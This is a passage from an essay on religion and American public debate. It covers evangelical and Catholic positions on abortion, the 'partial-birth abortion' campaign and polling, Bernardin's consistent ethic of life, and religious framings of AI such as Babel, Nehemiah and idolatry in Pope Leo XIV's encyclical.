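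A minority opposed abortion much more firmly. In 1967 a fundamentalist Baptist association's newspaper, whose editor had the same Bible as Criswell, called abortion "mass murder".

### Why evangelicals changed

Randall Balmer, a historian of religion at Dartmouth College, offers the best-known explanation of why evangelicals entered politics. Dartmouth's *The Real Origins of the Religious Right* (2014) summarises an essay in which he says that they organised to defend segregation, and calls it a myth that anger at *Roe* drove them. According to Religion News Service, his later book cites as evidence that the federal government had moved to withdraw tax exemptions from Christian schools that refused to admit Black students.

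In *Fact-Checking Randall Balmer's Urban Legend on the Real Origin of the Religious Right*, the lawyer Jonathan Whitehead replies that the trigger was a 1978 tax proposal. Officials planned to presume that many church schools discriminated unless they could show otherwise, which angered evangelicals who opposed segregation as well as those who practised it. Balmer relies partly on the conservative organiser Paul Weyrich's remarks at a 1990 conference. Whitehead points out that in the published proceedings Weyrich blamed the government's treatment of Christian schools and did not mention segregation. But Weyrich also said there that abortion "wasn't sufficient" to start the movement, which supports half of Balmer's case.

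Williams gives more weight to theology. According to *'Roe v. Wade' Eroded the Church's Historic Pro-Life Consensus*, Christianity Today's 2025 review of his book on the subject, he argues that each denomination's position grew out of convictions it held before 1973. After *Roe*, many evangelicals came to see legal abortion as a sign of general moral decline, and they joined the campaign in order to restore Christian values to the law. In The Conversation, a scholar who was a Southern Baptist at the time instead emphasises the conservative wing that took over the denomination, and its beliefs about women and sexuality. First Things' *Evangelicals opposed abortion much earlier than you think* treats the permissive years as an interlude and attributes them partly to fears of overpopulation and a wish to resist Catholic reasoning. The journalist Frances FitzGerald told Christianity Today that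 there was no single cause.

Some of these accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they explain different things. Balmer's evidence is mostly about why evangelicals organised politically in the late 1970s, while Williams also explains what they believed about the foetus. In all of the accounts, evangelicals gave new weight to old passages, rather than discovering new ones, after the law, the pictures and their political allies had changed.

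Among Black Protestants, widespread moral disapproval of abortion was not enough to produce a movement. Williams notes that in surveys from the 1970s African Americans were more likely than white Catholics to oppose abortion, yet most activists in the 1960s had been white Catholic professionals. By the 1980s Black Protestant leaders increasingly supported abortion rights. Jesse Jackson, a Baptist minister and civil rights leader, opposed abortion in 1977 but had changed his position by 1983.

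### One procedure with a memorable name

By the mid-1990s opponents of abortion had failed to overturn *Roe* or amend the Constitution, and they began to campaign against a single procedure, intact dilation and extraction, in which a doctor partly delivers the foetus before ending its life. The political scientists Simon and Jerit (2007), in *Toward a Theory Relating Political Discourse, Media, and Public Opinion*, found that an early label, "brain suction abortion", appeared in Ohio in February 1995 but did not catch on, possibly because it was too graphic. The later label "partial-birth abortion" did catch on, and newspapers in their sample used it 14 times as often as the medical term. The Guttmacher Institute, which supports abortion rights, objects that opponents coined the phrase and that its lack of medical meaning left people confused about what the laws would forbid.

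Campaigners were open about their reasons for choosing this procedure. Klusendorf (2009), in *Partial Birth Abortion*, wrote that they could win by forcing opponents "to defend killing babies". In *Don't Only Say "Partial-Birth Abortion"* (2001), the Life Issues Institute told supporters that many listeners stopped paying attention at the word "abortion", and advised them to talk about killing babies during delivery before naming the procedure.

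Congress passed bans in 1996 and 1997, but President Clinton vetoed both because they had no exception for the mother's health. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a similar Nebraska law by five votes to four. President Bush signed a federal ban in November 2003, with an exception only to save the mother's life, and the court upheld it in 2007. As FAIR's *Framing the abortion ruling* points out, the law banned a method of abortion, not abortion at a particular stage of pregnancy. A doctor could still legally perform an abortion at the same stage by another method, so the ban probably prevented few abortions directly.

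A ban on partial-birth abortion was popular from the start. Gallup found that 57% of Americans would vote for one in 1996 and 70% in January 2003. But in a May 1996 poll cited in Crisis Magazine's *Partial Birth the Sequel*, only 28% knew what a partial-birth abortion was, so much of the early support must have been a reaction to the name and the description in the question. Gallup's *Americans Agree With Banning "Partial-Birth Abortion"* (2003) reports that by the time Bush signed the law, even half of those who called themselves pro-choice wanted the procedure illegal.

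Simon and Jerit tested the effect of the wording in the summer of 2001. They edited a *New York Times* article about a proposed ban into three versions and gave them to 150 people, while another 35 read nothing. Everyone then rated their support for a ban on a scale of 1 to 7.

| Word used in the article | Average support for a ban |
|---|---|
| "Fetus" throughout | 3.96 |
| "Baby" throughout | 4.84 |
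| Both, equally often | 4.84 |
| No article | 4.91 |

People who read an article that used "baby" showed no more support than people who read nothing. Simon and Jerit think most participants already associated the procedure with the word, after years of hearing politicians and journalists use it. Support fell among both Republicans and Democrats when the article used "fetus" throughout, but not when it used both words. The experiment did not test the effect of the label "partial-birth abortion", because the question every participant answered used it.

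It is less clear whether the campaign changed what people thought about abortion in general. Gallup's figures moved in its favour:

| | September 1995 | October 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Call themselves pro-choice | 56% | 48% |
| Call themselves pro-life | 33% | 45% |
| Want abortion legal in any circumstances | 31% | 26% |
| Want it legal only in certain circumstances | 54% | 55% |
| Want it illegal in all circumstances | 12% | 17% |

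Gallup's *Public Opinion About Abortion* notes that support for unrestricted abortion fell sharply in July 1996, just as the national debate about the procedure began. The timing suggests that the debate caused the fall, but there was no comparable country without the debate to check this against, and the change did not last on every measure. In Pew Research Center's *Views on abortion, 1995-2026* (2026), the share of Americans who wanted abortion legal in all or most cases was 60% in 1995, fell to 47% in 2009, and was back at 60% in January 2026. Campaigners had found a procedure that most people would condemn, but many of those people did not condemn other abortions.

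### Bernardin's consistent ethic of life

Others had tried to widen the frame that these campaigners narrowed. In a lecture at Fordham University in December 1983, Joseph Bernardin, the cardinal archbishop of Chicago, proposed "a consistent ethic of life" that would cover abortion, nuclear war, the death penalty and care for the dying. He had just become chairman of the American bishops' committee on abortion, and earlier that year he had led the drafting of the bishops' letter on nuclear weapons.

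Bernardin (1983), in *A Consistent Ethic of Life*, connected these issues through a strict principle and a broader duty. Under the principle, nobody may intentionally kill the innocent, so abortion is wrong and so is bombing a city, even in retaliation. The duty required people who defended a child's right to be born to also support the hungry, the homeless, the unemployed and undocumented immigrants, which for Bernardin meant taking positions on taxes, welfare and health care. He thought such an ethic was urgent because new technology let people do almost anything, so they had to decide which uses of it were always wrong.

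Bernardin said the ethic would need a constituency to be effective, but it attracted only a small one. Some activists embraced it. Daniel Berrigan, who had hammered on nose cones in the first Plowshares action, was arrested in 1991 for helping to block an abortion clinic. Ron Sider, the evangelical who later lobbied for the Endangered Species Act, published *Completely Pro-Life* in 1987, and supporters set up a political action committee to help candidates who agreed with them. But progressive evangelicals were a small minority, and the Catholic bishops who had promoted the idea soon divided over it.

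Church Life Journal's *Catholics and the Rise and Fall of a Consistent Life Ethic* traces that division to the 1984 election. Geraldine Ferraro, the Democratic vice-presidential candidate, was a Catholic who supported abortion rights. She agreed with the bishops on 44 of the 60 issues in their political guide, while the Republican platform agreed with them on only 16. But for John O'Connor, the archbishop of New York, her position on abortion outweighed the rest, and he could not see how a Catholic could in good conscience vote for a candidate who explicitly supported abortion. Seventeen bishops in New England called abortion "the critical issue", while 23 other bishops protested that the church was neglecting the threat of nuclear war. O'Connor's side grew over the following years, with support from John Paul II. The theologian Cathleen Kaveny wrote in Commonweal in 2013 that it would be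 an understatement to say the consistent ethic had not caught on with the American bishops.

The ethic was so broad that it was hard to organise around. A voter who accepted all of it had no party to vote for, and each issue Bernardin added brought new opponents. Someone who wanted to ban abortion and keep the death penalty could also point out that Genesis 9:6 seems to require execution for murder, or that a murderer is not innocent. O'Connor's rule was much easier to apply, since a voter needed to know only one thing about a candidate. According to The Stream's *Pope Leo XIV links abortion to death penalty*, some critics also feared that the ethic would give Catholics an excuse to vote for candidates who supported abortion rights. But breadth may not be the whole explanation, because the two parties were also moving apart on abortion, which would have strained any coalition between them.

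Pope Leo XIV, who grew up near Chicago, has revived the idea. Asked by a reporter in September 2025 about the Chicago archdiocese's plan to honour Dick Durbin, a senator who supports abortion rights, Leo said that somebody who opposes abortion but favours the death penalty "is not really pro-life" (Winfield's *Someone against abortion but in favor of death penalty 'is not really pro-life'* (2025)). He extended the same criticism to the treatment of immigrants (Giangrave and Burke's *Pope Leo XIV says 'inhuman treatment of immigrants' in the U.S. isn't 'pro-life'* (2025)). He had endorsed Bernardin's ethic in a speech in 2023, before he became pope, according to the Daily Compass, a Catholic site critical of it. In a message to opponents of the death penalty, he said that a society must protect "the sanctity of human life" to flourish (Equal Justice Initiative's *Pope Leo Affirms Support for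 Abolition of the Death Penalty* (2026)). The related idea of human dignity is central to his encyclical on AI.

### Believers who defend abortion rights

Many believers reject the claim that an embryo has the same moral status as a child. Jewish scholars have for centuries argued that abortion is sometimes permissible, citing Exodus 21, in which a man who causes a miscarriage is fined but one who kills the woman is put to death. Traditional Jewish law puts the woman's life first until the child is born. By the early 1970s almost every mainline Protestant denomination in the United States wanted more liberal abortion laws. Harry Blackmun, who wrote the *Roe* opinion, was a Methodist, and his reasoning echoed a statement by his church. Williams suggests that *Roe* could be called a liberal Protestant decision.

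Catholics have disagreed as well. Thomas Aquinas and most other late medieval theologians believed that the soul arrived some time after conception, and regarded an early abortion as a lesser sin than murder. In 1984 Catholics for a Free Choice published an advertisement in the *New York Times*, signed by 97 people, saying abortion could sometimes be a moral choice. The group's leaders argued that the church had never infallibly defined when a foetus becomes a person, so a woman had to follow her own conscience. The bishops replied that nobody may rely on a doubtful opinion when a life could be at stake. Defenders of the church's position add that medieval theologians considered even early abortion sinful, and based their view of when the soul arrives on Aristotle's biology rather than scripture.

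Other believers think the decision about abortion belongs to the woman, even if the foetus has considerable value, because pregnancy uses her body and may endanger her health. In another article in Commonweal, a writer sympathetic to Bernardin observed that his lecture mentioned abortion ten times but never mentioned women. The famous photographs also leave the woman out, usually showing the foetus as if it were floating alone.

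People can also consider abortion wrong without wanting to ban it. Mario Cuomo, the Catholic governor of New York, argued in 1984 that his church did not require him to turn every moral teaching into law, and pointed out that its bishops no longer campaigned against legal divorce or contraception. Most American Catholics seem to have agreed with him. In a 1989 survey cited by Church Life Journal, 63% called abortion murder but only 25% wanted to ban it altogether.

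## The Tower of Babel in Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI

*Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, opens with two Hebrew Bible stories about building and reaches its main requests to governments about a hundred paragraphs later. Many opponents of abortion, by contrast, knew which act they condemned before they agreed on a biblical text. Leo signed the encyclical on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the hardships of factory workers, and presented it at the Vatican on 25 May.

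### A tower and a wall

The story of Babel takes up the first nine verses of Genesis 11. Everyone speaks one language. People settle on a plain called Shinar, learn to bake bricks, and decide to build a city and a tower with its top in the heavens. They want to make a name for themselves, and they fear being scattered over the earth. God comes down to look. He remarks that they are one people with one language, and that nothing they propose will now be impossible for them. He confuses their speech so that they cannot understand each other, and he scatters them, so they stop building. Babel is also the Hebrew name for Babylon, and the writer connects it with a verb meaning "to confuse".

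In the Babel story, God never says what the builders did wrong, and there is no mention of anyone getting hurt. Christians have usually read the story as a warning against pride.

The second story takes place long afterwards, when the Babylonians have destroyed Jerusalem and deported many of its people. Nehemiah, a Jewish official at the Persian court, gets the king's permission to go back and repair the city's walls. Leo focuses mainly on how Nehemiah did this, writing that he "did not impose solutions from above" but called the families together, gave each a section of wall and listened to their concerns.

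Leo writes that humanity faces "a pivotal choice" between a new Tower of Babel and a city where God and human beings live together. He develops the contrast in paragraphs 7 to 10. The builders of Jerusalem also share a language, he says, but it is a language of communion rather than uniformity, and people keep their own roles. He then describes a modern "Babel syndrome", whose symptoms are a worship of profit that sacrifices the weak, a uniformity that erases differences, and the pretence that a single language, "even a digital one", can turn everything about a person into data and performance. In paragraph 16 he urges readers to abandon the tower.

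The contrast owes a good deal to Augustine, the fifth-century bishop who divided humanity into an earthly city, whose members love themselves, and a heavenly city, whose members love God. Genealogies of Modernity's *Pathways, May 2026* (2026) explains that Leo combined these two cities with the Bible's Babel and Jerusalem. The theologian Matthew Shadle (2026), in *Build the Wall!*, also finds that the encyclical relies heavily on Augustine's *City of God*. Augustine's influence helps explain why Leo presents the choice so starkly. But Augustine thought the two cities were mixed until the Last Judgement, so a follower of his could not easily label one company Babel and another Jerusalem.

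### Whom the encyclical defends and whom it blames

Babel has an advantage as a moral frame because Jews and Christians of every kind know the story, as do many people who are neither. Nehemiah is much less familiar. The Babel story has no victim, but later readers have supplied one. *The Pope Found Babel in AI. Here's What Rabbis Saw* (Polonetsky and Tene, 2026) retells a rabbinic legend in which the tower grew so tall that it took a year to carry a brick to the top. The builders sat down and wept when a brick fell, but nobody stopped when a worker fell to his death. The Monastery of the Holy Cross, a Benedictine community in Chicago, suggests that Israelites who remembered their slavery in Egypt would have asked "Whose backs were broken" as soon as they heard about bricks.

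Leo also has to look outside the Babel verses for victims. He writes about people whom AI excludes and about the hidden workers who label data and screen disturbing material for AI companies, and he returns to victims in his fifth chapter. McKeown (2026), in *What Does ChatGPT Have to Do With Slavery?*, reports that the theologian Léocadie Lushombo called this attention to digital workers "prophetic" and urged people to find out how their use of AI affects others. In his address at the launch, Leo described algorithms that use biased data and can block people's access to health care, jobs and security (Holy See Press Office, *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026).

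These injuries are real and happening now, but the victims are mostly identified as categories of people. A campaigner would still have to find a particular data worker or rejected patient, as the debt campaigners found Joao in Mozambique.

It is harder to say whom Leo holds responsible. Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* lists the concentration of technological power in a handful of corporations among his main subjects. A handful of corporations is a fairly small target, but a "syndrome" is something people suffer from, and the choice between Babel and Jerusalem belongs to humanity as a whole. Leo's corporations are a general group and his syndrome is an abstract cause, and the demonstrators Ketelaars surveyed repeated both kinds of blame less often than blame for a specific person or organisation. Genesis does not help him here, since it never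 names the builders. (Later tradition blamed Nimrod, a hunter and king whom the previous chapter connects with Babel.)

### What governments could be shown to have done

The encyclical's requests to governments are mostly in paragraphs 105 to 110. They vary a great deal in how easily anyone could check them.

| Request | Could anyone show that a government had met or refused it? |
|---|---|
| Legal frameworks for AI (105–106) | Only roughly. Anyone can see whether a law exists, but a weak law might count |
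| Independent oversight (105–106) | Yes, for the most part. An oversight body either has powers, money and independence from the companies or it does not |
| Politics able to slow things down (107) | Only if the government has written the power into law or has used it |
| "Disarming" AI (110) | No, unless the word refers to particular weapons |

A government could claim to have met the first request without changing anything. European Union members, for instance, could point to the AI Act, adopted in 2024. Independent oversight is the most promising demand of the four, because an opponent would have to argue openly that companies should supervise themselves. A campaigner would still need to specify details that the encyclical leaves to legislators, such as which systems the overseers would inspect and whether they could stop a company from releasing one.

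Paragraph 107 asks for the capacity to slow AI down, which a parliament could have and never use. When a pause in AI development became a public controversy in September 2026, Wysocki (2026), in *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'*, pointed out that Leo had been talking about one long before. But a pause needs a starting date and a list of what has to stop, and the request in paragraph 107 falls well short of the prohibition on superintelligence that some religious critics want.

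Leo said at the launch that he had deliberately chosen the encyclical's most memorable verb, "disarm", because the moment needed words "capable of attracting attention, awakening consciences". He compared it with the church's long campaign for nuclear disarmament. The word also recalls Isaiah's swords and ploughshares, although in that address he quoted Paul's letters instead. Leo defined disarming AI as freeing it from "logics" that make it an instrument of domination, exclusion and death. The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker than it looks, because inspectors can count warheads but not logics. Governments could sign or refuse a treaty banning weapons that choose their own targets, but his definition covers far more than weapons.

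*Rerum Novarum* was more definite on some points. Leo XIII defended workers' right to form associations and said a wage had to be enough to support a worker who lived frugally. Everyone in a factory in 1891 would know whether the employer recognised a union. But that encyclical appeared after decades of industrial conflict, when workers already knew what they wanted. Leo XIV is writing at a much earlier stage, and he said at the launch that the church does not possess "technical answers".

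### Unfounded fears and a guest from Anthropic

The encyclical says much more about present AI harms than about catastrophic AI risk. People who think warnings of human extinction are exaggerated can quote paragraph 14, which warns against unfounded fears, or Leo's remarks at the launch, where he told his audience not to fear AI but to keep asking what it means for human beings.

But in the same address Leo also repeated Paul's advice to stay awake, and said he had heard "very troubling voices" about weapons so autonomous that people can hardly govern them. That was the closest he came at the launch to describing a loss of human control. He was talking about machines that armies decide to build, and did not mention a system that might escape its makers or act against humanity as a whole. The warning in paragraph 14 applies only to baseless fears, so it does not rule out such a danger. Believers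 who disagree about catastrophe would have to argue about the evidence, much as creation care activists and the Cornwall Alliance argued about climate science after both had claimed stewardship.

Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic who leads its research into what happens inside AI models, spoke at the encyclical's launch. Fortune (2026) described the oddity of a self-declared atheist and billionaire sitting beside the pope. In remarks published by Anthropic (2026), Olah said that every leading AI laboratory, including his own, works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing. He mentioned commercial pressure, geopolitical pressure, pride and ambition. He asked for critics outside the industry whom those incentives could not influence.

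Olah then named three questions where he thought the church's voice was most needed. The first was how to share the gains from AI with poor countries if it replaces human labour on a very large scale. He said no mechanism exists for doing this. The second was what a flourishing life would look like in a world full of AI models. The third was the nature of the models themselves. His team finds internal states in them that function like joy or fear, but he said he did not know what that meant. He did not list catastrophe, although he did call for people who "insist on safety".

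Olah's presence could make the encyclical more credible, as Admiral Carroll made the peace groups more credible, because a man who builds AI systems is harder to dismiss as ignorant of them. But Carroll had left the defence establishment, while Olah still had a large stake in his company's success. His presence also made it less clear who was to blame. If Anthropic is helping to build the tower, its co-founder was an odd guest, and if it isn't, the story of Babel offers no obvious way to tell which companies are.

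Leo evidently thought the conversation was worth this drawback. He thanked Olah by name and accepted an invitation "to walk together". Jim Ball had similarly gone to Detroit to ask car executives for cleaner vehicles, and campaigners need to speak to the people who can grant what they want. Olah gave the best reason for not relying on conversation alone when he said that the laboratories' incentives influence even people who mean well.

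### Nehemiah's walls

Cathleen Chopra-McGowan, who teaches Hebrew Bible at Santa Clara University, argued in America Magazine that neither story fits the contrast Leo draws between them. On her reading, God stops the builders of Babel because they really are powerful, as he says in Genesis 11:6. She compares this with the story of Adam and Eve, in which God keeps immortality for himself. She sees both as part of a pattern in Genesis in which God limits what humans can do. The scattering punishes the builders' pride, but it also prevents them from gathering too much power in one place.

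Her reading would make Babel a better text for people worried about catastrophic AI risk. If the builders' fault was pride, they could repent and carry on building, but if the danger was their power, somebody had to limit it however humble they became. In Genesis, however, God imposes the limit and asks no human to do it. Someone who already believes that God would not let humanity destroy itself could find support for that in the story.

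Leo's use of Nehemiah raises more problems. In the last chapter of the Book of Nehemiah, Nehemiah confronts Judeans who have married foreigners and boasts, "I beat some of them and pulled out their hair." Chopra-McGowan describes him as an administrator who managed imperial resources and enforced compliance, and she thinks this side of him matters when many people fear that AI will increase surveillance and central control. Walls are also a risky image because they separate insiders from outsiders.

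Shadle had a similar reaction. He found the wall jarring because Pope Francis had so often told people to build bridges, not walls, partly in response to Donald Trump's immigration policy.

Leo seems to have expected the complaint. He said at the launch that the image of walls "does not legitimize closures or divisions" and that it invites everyone to do their part. In paragraph 242 he cites the Book of Revelation, in which a new Jerusalem comes down from heaven with gates that never close, and says that its walls are no longer fortifications. Shadle concludes from this passage that building such walls is not very different from building bridges, and adds that the walls stand for the whole city, a common symbol of God's kingdom. Chopra-McGowan grants that an encyclical, like a sermon, selects from scripture, and that what she describes complicates Leo's use of Nehemiah without invalidating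 it.

These replies show that Leo doesn't want to exclude anyone, but they also imply that the image of Nehemiah's wall needs correcting with a different part of the Bible. Most people who hear about the encyclical will never read as far as paragraph 242, and those in the United States are likely to associate a wall with the border.

The harsher Nehemiah may be closer to what Leo is asking for. Legal frameworks and independent oversight do impose solutions from above, and a regulator who only convened the companies and listened to their concerns would do little to regulate them. Leo could reasonably answer that people accept rules more readily when they have helped to make them, but somebody still has to enforce the rules against a company that disagrees.

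### Babel as empire, and many languages as a gift

Jewish interpreters have often treated the tower as a story about domination. The medieval commentator Nachmanides, as Polonetsky and Tene explain, thought the builders were reversing God's blessing to spread out and fill the earth. Jonathan Sacks, a British rabbi, called the story the Bible's first criticism of empire, the attempt to force one order and one language on everybody. On this view, God intended human beings to differ, and the scattering restored their differences. Genesis 10 offers some support for this because, as the Archdiocese of Washington notes, it already describes Noah's descendants spreading into many lands with many languages.

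Much of this agrees with Leo, who also objects to uniformity. The disagreement is over policy. Polonetsky and Tene think law and democratic institutions should have final authority over AI, but they use Babel to argue against a single global framework for it. They say the differences between national rules may be the last safeguard against any one company or country deciding everyone else's future.

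This reading of Babel is a serious challenge to anyone who thinks catastrophic AI risk requires a treaty binding every country, because opponents could call the treaty a new Tower of Babel. Supporters might reply that countries can agree on one prohibition and still differ about everything else, as they have with chemical weapons. Leo's distinction between uniformity and communion would support that reply, though Genesis 11 alone would not.

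The same two writers see a different danger in the confusion of tongues. In another rabbinic story, a builder asks his partner for an axe, receives a shovel and attacks him. The writers fear that machines more capable than people could design markets and institutions that nobody understands. People would then live in them as ants live among humans, unable to correct or consent to them. This fear is closer to catastrophic AI risk than the usual lesson about pride, although the harm would come from incomprehension and might not involve a machine with harmful goals.

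A writer for AEI, a Washington think tank, disputes Leo's point about language. The writer argues that language models work with a huge variety of human speech and writing, so they expand people's understanding of language rather than flatten it. This objection is fair but limited, because Leo's complaint was mainly about turning a person into data. A system can translate well between Swahili and Portuguese while an employer uses it to rank job applicants by a score.

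### Whether Babel condemns an act

One could also object that the image of Babel condemns a motive more than an act. In *Babel versus Nehemiah*, Stump says that bricks and mortar are not the problem in the story, and that Babel can stand for building "because we can" without asking whether we should. On this reading, two laboratories could train the same model on the same chips, one out of vanity and the other out of concern for the sick, and only the first would be building Babel. Augustine's influence adds to the problem because his cities differ in what their citizens love. Outsiders cannot see what a chief executive loves, and most executives would say they had asked whether they should build.

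The choice between the tower and the wall can lead to questions about private life, as it does in Marion Miner's column for the Catholic diocese of Lincoln, Nebraska. Miner suggests that people ask how a piece of technology is affecting them and their families. These are sensible questions for a household, but they don't address what a government or a company should do.

This complaint has several answers. The encyclical's later paragraphs ask for measures that governments would have to take, whatever anyone's motives. The Babel syndrome covers both attitudes and conduct, such as sacrificing the weak for profit. Leo also contrasts two ways of organising work as well as two states of mind. Anyone can check whether the people a technology affects had a part in decisions about it, just as one could check whether each family in Jerusalem had a section of wall.

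Those answers defend the encyclical better than they defend the image of the tower. Leo does not want people to stop building AI, although "Stop building the tower" sounds like a demand that they should. He told the launch audience that AI could be "a construction site of history" and could serve human life. Listeners will ask for more than Leo does if they take the tower to mean all of AI, and they may ask for nothing if they take it to mean arrogance.

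Campaigners who need a definite act could find one in Nehemiah 5, where poor families complain that they have mortgaged their fields and given up their children to slavery to pay their creditors. Nehemiah tells the nobles and officials to stop charging interest and return the fields that very day, and he makes them swear to it in front of priests. The chapter has victims, offenders, a demand and a deadline. But it is about debt, so campaigners would have to explain what corresponds to the fields in the case of AI.

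### What Catholic bodies have done with the encyclical

Pope Leo XIV approved a Vatican commission on AI before the encyclical appeared. According to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Pope Leo XIV* (2026), the decision was dated 12 May and the Vatican made it public four days later. The same dicastery's *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (2026) reports that the commission met on 17 June, with members from four Vatican departments and three pontifical academies. Its job is to coordinate the Vatican's work on AI, including its use of the technology.

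*Jesuits to Congress* (Desciak, 2026) reports that on 2 June the Jesuit Conference of Canada and the United States wrote to congressional leaders about the encyclical's implications for AI policy. Later that month, Catholic policy experts quoted in *Pope Leo XIV’s Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill* (Flores, 2026) said the encyclical was shaping conversations in Congress and could lead to rules on children's online safety and protection for workers. These experts have an interest in believing the encyclical is influential, but their choice of subjects is informative because both involve people a legislator can picture.

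In August, Leo himself asked a group of Catholic legislators to establish oversight of AI (Arocho Esteves (2026), in *Pope urges lawmakers to protect families as AI reshapes daily life*). He told them that algorithms were creating a new form of domination and that AI threatened the family, according to Gioino (2026), in *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*. By then, Bill Gates and a Silicon Valley congressman had endorsed the encyclical. McLellan (2026), in *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical*, saw their endorsements as signs that it was gaining support among technology leaders and policymakers. However, most of the encyclical's requests are so broad that endorsing it commits a supporter to little.

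The American bishops went furthest. On 16 September their administrative committee met representatives of technology companies and set up a task force on AI and human dignity, chaired by Oscar Cantù, the bishop of San Jose in Silicon Valley. More than a dozen bishops then went to Capitol Hill to ask members of Congress for "meaningful safety guardrails" on AI and for legislation to protect children online (USCCB's *U.S. Bishops’ Administrative Committee Establishes a Task Force on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). In their statement, the bishops referred to "real and present dangers" and the need to guarantee human oversight. They quoted the encyclical's appeal to "build forms of cooperation" but mentioned neither Babel nor Nehemiah.

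The bishops may have needed only the pope's authority, which would limit their reach, because Shin and Preston found that an encyclical's effect on readers depended on what they already thought of the pope. The bishops' request about children is much easier to check than their other request, because Congress will either pass a bill or fail to. But members of Congress had been proposing such bills since at least 2022, so if one passes, it will be hard to tell how much the encyclical contributed.

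## Idolatry, playing God and end-times prophecy in religious responses to AI

Religious speakers apply other biblical images to AI besides Babel. Some call it a golden calf, others accuse its makers of playing God, and some preachers find it in the Book of Revelation. Believers can quickly tell from each image that something is wrong. The images are less helpful for deciding whether anyone should build a machine that people may be unable to control, which is the most important question for catastrophic AI risk.

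### The calf, the silent idols and the carpenter

Speakers who call AI an idol mostly rely on three passages. In Exodus 32, Moses has been up Mount Sinai so long that the Israelites ask his brother Aaron to make them a god to lead them. Aaron melts down their gold earrings and makes a calf, which they worship. Psalm 115 mocks idols that have mouths but cannot speak and eyes but cannot see, and adds that people who make or trust them will become like them. Isaiah 44 ridicules a carpenter who burns half a tree to roast his dinner and keep warm, then carves the other half into a god and asks it to save him.

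In Christianity Today's *The Silicon Calf* (2025), A. G. Elrod, who teaches AI ethics in the Netherlands, argues that enthusiasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI) want certainty, as the Israelites did. AGI would be able to do any intellectual task a human can. Elrod cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who has said AGI will cure all diseases, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who has spoken of "the glorious future". But Elrod says he would accept a cancer treatment that AGI had helped to discover. He objects to the hope people place in AGI and does not ask anyone to stop building it.

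The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI that Pope Francis approved, makes a similar argument. It defines idolatry as putting something human-made in God's place, and warns that AI may be more seductive than the old idols because it can speak, or at least seem to. Since people build AI and train it on human writing, anyone who worshipped it would really be worshipping humanity. Levenstrong's *Made In Our Own Image* (2026) reaches much the same idea through the philosopher Ludwig Feuerbach, who argued in 1841 that God is a projection of human qualities. Levenstrong had recently heard a former interim chief executive of OpenAI declare, in Levenstrong's own church, that humanity was giving birth to a new species.

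Hardly anyone literally worships AI. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on self-driving cars, founded a church to do so, closed it in 2021 and relaunched it in 2023, when he said that a "couple thousand people" were joining him (The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*). Most critics therefore use a broader definition of idolatry. The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian news site, borrows one from the pastor Tim Keller, who said that idols are usually good things that people treat as ultimate things. By this standard, a believer who consults a chatbot before praying may be an idolater. This definition covers many more people, but outsiders can seldom tell who meets it.

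### Whether an idol can be dangerous

The biblical writers thought idols were powerless. Jeremiah tells the Israelites not to fear them, because they can do neither harm nor good (Jeremiah 10:5). People who warn of an AI catastrophe, by contrast, think AI will be able to do a great deal, including things its makers never intended.

Most writers who call AI an idol agree with the biblical prophets that an idol is not a god. Howland (2023) noted that the golden calf could not talk and that today's idols can, but only in a "ventriloquised" human voice. *Image and Artifact* (2026), an evangelical statement on AI with 24 articles that each affirm one belief and deny another, says that a machine cannot become a god and that the danger is that people will treat it as one. *What Hath Silicon Valley to Do with Jerusalem?* (2026), a post introducing the statement, says that evangelicals had responded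 to AI with alarm or enthusiasm but without much theology.

James McGrath, who teaches New Testament at Butler University in Indiana, writes in Patheos' *Religion And Rogue AI* (2026) that his big concern is "that humans will treat the work of their hands as divine", more than that AI will become sentient and rebel. A week later, in Patheos' *Agentic AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he told readers that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, are not Skynet, the computer network that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, and directed attention to "the humans holding the keys". He was once less dismissive of powerful AI, telling The Daily Beast's *The New Religions Obsessed With AI* that he found its potential "to transcend us" interesting.

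McGrath is right that people are responsible for what they build. But warnings of catastrophe mostly don't depend on sentience, because a system that competently pursued the wrong goal could do as much harm without an inner life. This point is compatible with the theology of *Image and Artifact*, which already distinguishes competence from comprehension and calls today's machines formidable at narrow tasks. But none of its articles discusses what would happen if a machine escaped its makers' control.

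The two dangers may also be connected. The physician and ethicist John Wyatt uses Isaiah's idols to think about AI in a Beatrice Institute podcast episode. According to the episode's introduction, idols with no power of their own still gain a strange power over people. *Antiqua et Nova* notes that humanity is increasingly ceding control of the world's resources to machines. If people trusted AI enough to let it run weapons, banks and power grids, they would have given a powerless idol real power. On this reading, idolatry is one way people could cause a catastrophe, and a preacher could condemn it without deciding whether machines can rebel. The argument is weaker if an AI system takes control from people who never trusted it.

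The idolatry frame could also make people less willing to worry about AI. *Image and Artifact* includes fear, along with trust, devotion and hope, among the things that believers owe to God and must not give to a machine. A listener could conclude that anyone who fears superintelligence has already made an idol of it. *Image and Artifact* does not go that far, and the conclusion does not follow, because people can fear a danger and protect others from it without worshipping it.

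The Vatican's note discusses existential risk in its section on war. It says that the danger "demands serious attention", but that misuse by people with malicious intentions is more immediate and pressing. The same section repeats Pope Francis's call for a ban on using autonomous weapons, because no machine should ever choose to kill a human being. This call for a ban is based on the value of human life, and it is far more definite than anything in the paragraphs on idolatry.

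### Makers, users and sacrifices

In Exodus, the people who ask for the golden calf are as guilty as Aaron, who makes it, and Isaiah's carpenter worships the idol he makes. With AI, a few companies build the systems and a very large number of people, including many churchgoers, use them. The charge of idolatry therefore tends to become advice to users. In a Fox News column, *What would Jesus say about AI?*, Hamlin (2026) asks whether people are building another golden calf and worries about the online voices that compete with Jesus for his attention. The evangelicals who asked what Jesus would drive had the same difficulty, since many of the people they hoped to recruit owned the cars they criticised.

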